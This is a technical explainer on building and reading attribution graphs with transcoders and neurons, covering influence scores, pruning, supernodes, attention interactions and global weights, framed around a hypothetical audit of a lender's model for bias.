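If the threshold is 1.5, the Texas feature is active with a value of 2.2, and the edges add up to that value. If the total had been 1.4, the feature would have been inactive and absent from the graph.

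Real features are usually further apart, so the full formula adds up every route between them. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

The source writes to several layers, and the sum has one term for each of those layers before the target. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the target, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version to trace Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text.

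A computer finds all the edges into a target at once by running the frozen model backwards from it, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. It finds the edges into output nodes the same way, with a token's logit as the target. In February 2026, circuit-tracer, the main open-source tool for making these graphs, gained an option to trace the difference between two logits, according to Decode Research's *Releases* page. An auditor of the lender's model could use this option to trace what favoured "decline" over "approve".

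### Ranking nodes by influence

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers need a way to find the important ones. An edge measures only a direct effect, but a feature may affect the output mainly through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate an influence score that accounts for every path.

Take a graph with three nodes, Dallas, Texas and the output "Austin". Suppose the edge from Dallas to Texas is 2, the edge from Dallas to Austin is 1, and the edge from Texas to Austin is 3. The researchers first remove any minus signs and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. All of Texas's input comes from Dallas, so that edge becomes 1. Austin's input is a quarter from Dallas and three quarters from Texas. With the nodes in the order Dallas, Texas, Austin, and with a row for each target and a column for each source, this gives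 the matrix $A$ on the left:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ contains the one-step paths. Multiplying it by itself gives the two-step paths, of which there is only one here, from Dallas through Texas to Austin, with a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

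where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards, so no path can go on for ever. The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on "Austin". Dallas scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, although its direct edge is the weaker of the two, and Texas scores 0.75. If the graph has several possible output tokens, the researchers average the scores, weighting each token by its probability.

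Without the minus signs, influence shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction it pushes. A feature that pushed strongly towards approving a loan and one that pushed equally strongly towards refusing it would both rank highly, and an auditor would have to check the original edges to tell them apart.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output, traced along whole paths, that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

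Suppose that a fifth of Texas's input came from an error node and the rest from Dallas. Dallas's influence on the output would fall to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, which is the replacement score. The completeness score gives Austin a weight of 1 and Texas a weight of 0.75. None of Austin's direct input comes from errors, and 80% of Texas's comes from Dallas, so the score is (1 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75, or about 0.91.

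The gap between completeness and the replacement score widens on longer paths. In a chain of seven steps with a 10% error at each step, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The replacement score is more relevant for someone who wants to know whether a refusal goes back to a particular phrase in the application.

### Pruning the graph

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges the same way, with a cut-off of 98%. An edge scores highly if it supplies a large share of the input to an influential node. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

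The contributions of the deleted nodes have to go somewhere. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each deleted feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, so harsher pruning lowers both scores. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of a graph for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
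|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers describe their pruning cut-offs as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing a graph that a person can read. These cut-offs may not suit a bias audit. A feature that counts slightly against each of 10,000 applicants could have too little influence to be kept in any one of their graphs, even if it changed the decision for applicants close to the decision threshold. An auditor who suspected such a feature would have to look for it in the unpruned graphs.

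### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Researchers can build an attribution graph from either type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoder's graph.

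The completeness scores are almost the same, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from the per-layer transcoder's longer paths. In graphs for a prompt about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. If 80% of the input is explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% is still explained at the end, compared with about 40% when 78% is explained at each of 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the published replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

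Per-layer paths are longer because the model amplifies the same information at several layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so without this amplification, information written early would make up a shrinking share of it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer.

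The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the same example, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the per-layer graph is closer to its mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders are also larger, because each feature needs a decoder for every later layer. For a 16-layer model, they have about eight times as many decoder parameters (adjustable numbers) as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Lindsey and colleagues tested both types on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They found that cross-layer transcoders did better even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

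Lindsey and colleagues also found that a better imitation of the MLPs doesn't always produce a better graph. On GPT-2, adding a simple linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error without improving their replacement scores. Further training made the substitute model's outputs more like GPT-2's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried training directly for the replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Developers therefore still train for reconstruction and check the graphs afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then using pruning to simplify the graph further.

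### Tracing neurons directly

A graph made from the model's own neurons would need no transcoder and would have no reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons as a baseline and found them substantially worse than either type of transcoder. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair. They note that the baseline set all weakly active neurons to zero, and that nobody had reported results from running the tracing method on ordinary neurons.

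Earlier neuron studies measured the output of an MLP after it mixes its neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues, who tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, measured each neuron before the mixing. This change alone made the circuits, the sets of units needed to explain a behaviour, about 100 times smaller. They also replaced their previous scoring method with RelP, which freezes each neuron's non-linear response at its value on the prompt, much as Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention. RelP requires one backward run through the model instead of ten.

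The researchers tested a circuit by holding all the other neurons at their average activity and checking whether the model still preferred the correct form of a verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of this preference. When the researchers held those 200 neurons at their averages instead, almost all of the preference disappeared.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Changing the activity of a group altered the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of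 50 similar questions.

Neuron tracing also has drawbacks. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they chose their 23 neurons by hand. When two quantities are multiplied, RelP splits the credit equally between them, which hides their interaction, just as an even split does with Shapley values.

The case for neurons has since become stronger. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons in language models are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. A companion essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier used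 in much of the early work. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without any superposition. This happens if the model stores each concept in a separate direction but the directions don't line up with individual neurons. In that case a trained dictionary could still give cleaner units than the neurons do.

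A bias audit can use a neuron graph or a transcoder graph, and each leaves something uncertain. A neuron graph accounts for the whole computation, but a neuron labelled "motherhood" may also respond to something unrelated. A transcoder graph is likely to have clearer labels, but error nodes, which nobody can interpret, may account for part of a refusal.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often contains several features that play the same role. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, and all three features fed the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one supernode. The simplified graph has a path from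 each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature for saying its first letter, and from there to "DAG".

The researchers decided what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it was most active, the output tokens it made more likely, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and features in late layers usually promote particular outputs. Those in the middle are more abstract and harder to name. The researchers found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people also make mistakes. For example, one feature in the graphs of addition responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but the researchers had taken it to represent sums ending in 5.

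Features belong in the same supernode if they tend to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The edge between two supernodes is the average input that the target group's features receive from the source group. Features that get most of their input from outside their own group count for more in the average.

Grouping matters even more when an auditor compares graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. What a person would call the concept "say 'during'" was spread over many narrower features. Similarly, two mothers' loan applications might activate different motherhood features, and an auditor would see a common pattern only after grouping those features. The auditor's choice of which features to include may also make a path from motherhood to refusal look strong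 or weak.

### Automating the groups and labels

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that an experienced researcher takes about two hours to read a graph by hand. At that rate, reading graphs for 1,000 refusals would take a full-time worker about a year. Ameisen and colleagues tried some standard clustering methods, but none produced all the groups they needed.

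*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline of the same name that automates the whole process for neuron graphs. The pipeline gives each neuron an attribution profile, which lists how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Earlier methods labelled a neuron from the text immediately around the places where it was active, but the researchers found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

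ADAG treats two neurons as similar only if both their input lists and their output lists are similar. It scores the two kinds of list separately and takes the harmonic mean of the scores, which is low if either score is low. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 on inputs and 0.1 on outputs scores 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A standard algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, although a person chooses how many. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

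On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a common clustering method. The groups were still not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct clusters, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

The researchers also compared ADAG's descriptions with human labels for eight groups. Input lists predicted from ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the actual lists, compared with 0.78 for those predicted from the human labels. For output lists, the averages were 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the human labels. ADAG had an advantage because it had selected its descriptions from several candidates using the same measure.

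Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, works with transcoder features and uses fixed rules that a researcher can inspect. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related sentences, or probes. A program then records where each feature is most active across them. For the Dallas question, the program labelled one feature "Say (capital)" because in the probes it was active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". In the question itself, the feature was most active on "is", which alone might have suggested that it only detected that word. The rules sort features into four roles: detectors for one word, detectors for a family of related words, features for a relationship, and features that promote an output.

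The Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features, and the program put 458 of them into eight supernodes. When only the grouped features counted as explained, the graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A manually annotated graph for the same prompt used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

To check that the groups affected the model's behaviour, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state and amplified those for another. Starting from 49 other states, they redirected the model's answer to Austin in 40 cases with the automatic groups, 38 with the human-selected ones, and none with random features. The human selection was almost as effective as the automatic one, although it was much smaller.

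Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their high influence. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several combinations of supernodes for each pair and adjusted the strength. The method also did well on questions about who wrote a book (77.8%), but much worse on questions about painters (18.9%).

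These are short factual questions with known intermediate steps, so it is easy to tell whether a group makes sense. ADAG also found groups of neurons involved when an adversarial prompt made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice, which is closer to an audit. Groups are harder still to judge for a loan application, because nobody knows in advance which concepts should appear between the application and the decision.

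### Tools, models and costs

Anthropic released the open-source library circuit-tracer through its fellowship programme, in collaboration with the research group Decode Research. Users can run it themselves or make graphs on the Neuronpedia website. It can also change a feature's activity and show how the model's output responds. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in the public index of Python software, lists ready-made transcoders for these models, with sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters:

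| Model | Sizes | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, added transcoders for Llama 3 8B Instruct. That month, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could make graphs of Qwen 3 1.7B with extra nodes for attention, using a method from the OpenMOSS group.

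Until January 2026, circuit-tracer overstated the error nodes for transcoders with linear shortcuts, which affected some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Users of older graphs should therefore check which version produced them. The PyPI package comes from a copy of the code in another developer's account, so an auditor may prefer to install the library from Decode Research.

Making a graph takes little computing power once a transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model to a minute or two for the 14B version. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free graphics processors in Google Colab.

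Training the transcoder takes the most computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with more features and training text. Draye and colleagues' open-source library, CLT-Forge, makes such training easier for academic groups. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's internal activity on the training text from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but these aren't comparable with the scores for Anthropic's models because the models and prompts differ.

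The lender also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it couldn't trace a commercial model that it can use only through the developer's servers. The length of loan applications is another obstacle. At roughly 100 active features per token, a 1,000-token application would have about 100,000 active features, while circuit-tracer by default includes only the 7,500 it estimates to be most influential. Lindsey and colleagues list building graphs for texts of thousands of tokens among the field's open problems.

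## How do interactions between features show up in a graph?

No single edge in an attribution graph can show an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. This is because the contributions to a feature add up when attention is frozen.

The edges in an attribution graph may change from one prompt to another. A feature may cross its threshold, another may switch off, or an attention head may attend to a different word. Interactions show up as these changes, so finding an interaction usually means comparing graphs from different prompts.

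### The two-input example as a network

In the two-input example, the model penalises applicants for whom exactly one of the facts A and B is true. A network with two hidden features can compute the same score:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(A+B-1),$$

$$s = 0.1A + 0.1B - 0.6h_1 + 1.2h_2 .$$

The feature $h_1$ counts how many of the two facts are true, and $h_2$ is active only if both are. These are the graphs for two applicants, with a dash for each missing edge:

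| Edge | A only | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A → $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| B → $h_1$ | – | 1 |
| A → $h_2$ | – | 1 |
| B → $h_2$ | – | 1 |
| A → score | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B → score | – | 0.1 |
| $h_1$ → score | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| $h_2$ → score | – | 1.2 |
| **Score** | **−0.5** | **0.2** |

The lender rejects the first applicant. Apart from A's small direct effect, the first applicant's graph has only one path, which runs from A through $h_1$ to a penalty of 0.6. The second applicant also has A but is approved, and in the second graph $h_2$ appears and cancels the whole penalty from $h_1$. An auditor who saw only the first graph would wrongly conclude that the model penalises A.

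The auditor needs all four types of applicant to measure the interaction. Adding A lowers the score by 0.5 for someone with neither fact and raises it by 0.7 for someone who already has B. The difference between these effects, 1.2, is the size of the interaction. Adding A raises $h_1$ by 1 in both cases, so $h_1$ contributes nothing to the difference. Adding A raises $h_2$ only when B is present, and $h_2$ then adds 1.2 to the score, so the entire interaction comes from $h_2$.

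### Lookup features in addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines pairs of inputs in a similar way when it does arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues traced its answer to "calc: 36+59=" and found that some paths estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 both fed a feature for that pair of endings, which then promoted answers ending in 5. The researchers call this a lookup table feature because it works like one cell of an addition table.

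The lookup feature's two incoming edges look like any other pair of contributions. To find out when the feature was active, the researchers plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The plot described the feature completely for that task. Nobody could produce a complete description like this for loan applications.

They also tested the path by reversing the sign of some features' activity. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the lookup feature, but left the size estimate mostly intact. With the "6" features reversed, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

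The model needs lookup features because a single feature is active only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature that takes the two numbers directly as input is active for 1+4 and 2+3. The problems 1+3 and 2+4 use the same numbers in the same positions, so their weighted sums add up to the same total as those for 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold, so the feature is also active for a problem whose answer isn't 5. A feature that is active only when the answer is 5 needs an intermediate step.

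The same argument applies to the two-input example. Any feature that reads A and B directly and is active for both types of disadvantaged applicant must also be active for at least one of the other types. No first-layer feature can therefore match the group exactly, so a tester who checked only that layer, one feature at a time, would never find a perfect proxy, even though the network computes one by combining $h_1$ and $h_2$.

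### Comparing paired prompts

An auditor can't trace every application but can trace a few that differ in one chosen respect, such as "Ms" in place of "Mr". *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, finds important connections in a similar way, by comparing each prompt with a counterfactual version. One pair of prompts shows the effect of the change in one setting. To learn whether that effect depends on something else, such as a career break, the auditor needs four prompts, as in the two-input example.

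Two graphs can differ in thousands of places, and most of the differences may be irrelevant. Friedman and Song (2026) measured this problem on Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit-Diff*. They kept the prompt the same and edited a fact stored in the model, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then recorded how each feature's activity, influence and outgoing edges changed between the graphs from before and after the edit. To compare strong and weak features, they divided the change in activity by the larger of the two values. A feature that falls from 4 to 3 scores −0.25, and one that disappears, falling from 4 to 0, scores −1.

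Across 500 edits, an ordinary comparison was almost useless because 96.2% of the features in the edited model's graphs counted as more active than before. The researchers ran control prompts about facts that the edit should not have affected, and ignored any change smaller than the 99th percentile of the changes on those prompts. This reduced the share to 14.0%. For features counted as less active, the share fell from 48.2% to 3.2%. An auditor could set a similar minimum by changing something irrelevant to the loan, such as the name of the applicant's street.

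Friedman and Song also checked whether the features they found affected the output. In the unedited model, they activated the top 5% of newly active features together, which raised the score for the new answer by about 10 logits. Activating the same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by about 6. For features that supported the old answer, choosing by the comparison worked about as well as choosing by influence, or worse. The edit also made the transcoder a poorer match for the model, which may explain some of the changes. Paired prompts avoid this problem because the model stays the same.

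Even harmless differences in wording change a graph considerably. Birardi and Paulo compared the sets of features from graphs of similar questions with different wordings and subjects. On average, two sets shared only 29% to 47% of their combined features, depending on the type of question. Overlap was usually greatest in the early layers. If two real applications differ in many ways, the auditor can't attribute the differences between their graphs to the applicants' sex.

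Labels can also exaggerate a difference. Birardi and Paulo compared the question about Dallas with one about Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento. Their program put the same 15 features, which were active on both prompts, in a "Say (Austin)" group in one graph and a "Say (Sacramento)" group in the other. A reader who compared only the groups would think that one set of features had replaced another. An auditor should therefore compare the individual features before comparing the groups.

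### Features that are switched off

A network can also produce the scores in the two-input example by suppressing features:

$$g_1 = \text{ReLU}(A-B), \qquad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(B-A),$$

$$s = 0.1A + 0.1B - 0.6g_1 - 0.6g_2 .$$

For an applicant with A only, the graph again shows a path from A through a hidden feature to a penalty. For an applicant with both facts, A adds 1 to the input of $g_1$ and B subtracts 1, so $g_1$ is inactive and the graph leaves it out. The graph shows only two edges, each adding 0.1 directly to the score. It doesn't show that the model has a penalty or that B has switched it off.

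Ameisen and colleagues leave inactive features out of their graphs because a large transcoder has millions of them on any prompt. This omission matters when a model gives an answer because something has suppressed the alternative.

Anthropic's researchers found such a case when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, so it is weak or inactive on the Jordan question. A standard graph of the answer "Basketball" would therefore not show why the model answered instead of declining.

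To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared the two prompts and looked for features that were active on at least one of them. They then traced the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question and found negative edges from the known-answer features. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. But these experiments needed much stronger activity than the features normally have, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

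The calculation itself works just as well for an inactive feature. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) use transcoders trained on image generators to trace the total input to a feature before its threshold is applied. The contributions add up to that total, apart from a constant, whether or not the feature becomes active. For $g_1$, the contributions would be 1 from A and −1 from B.

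Choosing which of the millions of inactive features to trace is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that turn on. In the second network, removing B would activate $g_1$. Nobody has shown that this search is practical on a large model, so for now an auditor needs either a suspicion about which features to trace or a well-chosen pair of prompts.

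Suppression could matter in a bias audit. Suppose the lender's model has a penalty for career breaks that a feature for steady repayments normally switches off, but this works less well for mothers. A refused mother's graph would show the penalty, but it would not show that the penalty was switched off for a similar father, whose own graph would show no penalty.

### Attention as an interaction

Attention differs from the other parts of a graph because the calculation multiplies features together. To decide how strongly one position should draw on another, a head computes a score from the residual streams at both positions. In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the researchers expand this score into pairs of features:

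$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \cdots$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the current position (the query), and $x_k$ is the stream at the position it may draw on (the key). Their features have activities $a_i$ and $b_j$, each $v$ is a feature's vector, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The remaining terms cover constants and reconstruction errors.

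Suppose a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the weight for the pair is 0.5. Together they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, and if either were inactive they would add nothing. This one term of the sum is therefore an interaction between the two features, and it is visible on a single prompt.

The original graphs leave out the interactions between features that determine attention, because they treat attention as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" showed mainly that the model had copied "B" from the option list, and did not show how it had identified 1945 as correct.

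Kamath and colleagues filled this gap in two steps. They first calculated how much each attention head contributed to each edge, which they call the edge's head loadings. They then expanded the attention scores of the most important heads into pairs of features. For the question about the war, these heads attended to positions with an active "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the query position had features for answering a multiple-choice question. When they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

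A pair of prompts gave an even clearer case. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found little sign of this. Both graphs had strong edges from similar features on the word "banana", so those features did not explain the different answers. Different heads carried the edges in each case. One set responded when the colour and the object matched, and another when they did not. Replacing some "yellow" activity with "red" in the heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

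Neither "red" nor "banana" by itself is a sign of a false statement, so testing each feature separately would have missed the interaction between them. If a lender's model had an attention head that responded to a particular combination of job and sex, a standard graph might not show that interaction either.

### What attention tracing leaves unexplained

The number of pairs is a practical obstacle. With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for every head. Information can also pass through several heads between one transcoder feature and the next, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided these chains by building graphs from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But without transcoders, the edges through MLPs are no longer linear,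 so they may be accurate only very close to the original prompt.

The model also converts a head's scores for different positions into shares that add up to 1, so a position may receive little attention because another scored higher. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at every position, but someone has to pick out the important ones by hand. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes also prevented the researchers from tracing how the "correct answer" features arose.

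Those features may not be a general explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. The forum essay *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that they couldn't work if the options came before the question, because models read from left to right and nothing at an option's position could yet mark it as correct. In the essay's tests on Llama 3 models, similar attention heads were important whether the question or the options came first, which suggests a shared mechanism that doesn't depend on such features. The tests covered only the heads' direct effects on the output and used different models from Anthropic's.

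In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers returned to the head that selected the answer and examined it on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, including labels in a sentiment task and speakers' names in a dialogue. The researchers think this is one general behaviour, but they couldn't define it precisely enough to test.

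Luger and colleagues also studied a head that responded to places that didn't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the cities was abroad. In 98% of cases, the head linked the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, where the head also linked places in a single region and was sometimes active on text that wasn't about places. An auditor who used carefully written prompts to find a biased interaction would need to check whether it also occurs in real applications.

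Other researchers are trying to make attention easier to read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting examples to split a head's query-key interactions into a small number of readable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each position draws on fewer others. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. In an audit, however, the graph would describe the retrained model, which may not make decisions the same way as the lender's model.

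### Weights averaged over many prompts

Since an interaction involves several prompts, an alternative is to look for connections that hold across all of them, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. The simplest kind is the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the part of the weight between features $i$ and $j$ that comes from the direct path along the residual stream. It is the same on every prompt but leaves out any influence that passes through attention.

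Virtual weights suffer from interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two unrelated features may have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many were hard to interpret or had no clear link with games. To reduce this problem, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text:

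$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pieces of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, with more weight on text where the target is strongly active. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5, and on four prompts the source's activities are 2, 2, 0 and 4 while the target's are 1, 3, 0 and 0. The product of the two activities averages 2 and the target's activity averages 1, so the fraction is 2 and TWERA is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the two features were never active together, TWERA would be 0, however large the virtual weight. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense after this correction, although some with tiny virtual weights became strong only because the features were often active together.

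The correction also removes suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is again 0. In the second network for the two-input example, B has a weight of −1 on $g_1$, but $g_1$ is active only when B is absent. The averaged weights would show A feeding one penalty and B feeding another, but would not show that each fact cancels the other's penalty. In the first network, A and B both keep a weight of 1 on $h_2$, so the interaction would still be visible. An auditor using TWERA could therefore find the interaction in only one of the two networks, even though they give every applicant the same score.

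Restricting the analysis to a narrow task avoids this, because the auditor can then use the original virtual weights, including the negative ones. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. An auditor could similarly keep only the features active on loan applications. This would preserve the weight of −1 from B to $g_1$ but still miss any interaction that depended on attention.

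## Can an attribution graph reveal a feedback loop?

An attribution graph of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot contain a cycle, which is a path of edges that leads back to its starting node. The model computes each new token in one forward pass, in which information moves only to later layers and never to earlier positions in the text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw edges into a feature only from nodes at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions.

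Graphs may still help find feedback, depending on where it happens. Features can reinforce one another from layer to layer, and a single graph may show this. The text a model has just written can also affect what it writes next, and tracing that would take a series of linked graphs. A model's decisions can also change the data used to train the next model, but a graph of the model leaves out the part of this loop that runs through the outside world.

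### How a small effect builds up

Suppose the lender's model writes an assessment of each applicant, and a feature for doubt about the applicant is active in every sentence. The level of doubt in each sentence is 0.9 times the level in the previous one, plus 0.1 from the application. The table compares this case with one where the multiplier is 0.5.

| Sentence | Doubt with a multiplier of 0.9 | Doubt with a multiplier of 0.5 |
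|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The multiplier is the loop gain, the share of an effect that remains after one trip around the loop. If each trip adds $b$ and the gain $g$ is between 0 and 1, the level approaches $b/(1-g)$. With $b = 0.1$, the level approaches 1.0 when $g = 0.9$ and 0.2 when $g = 0.5$. With a gain of 1 or more, the level keeps rising until something else limits it.

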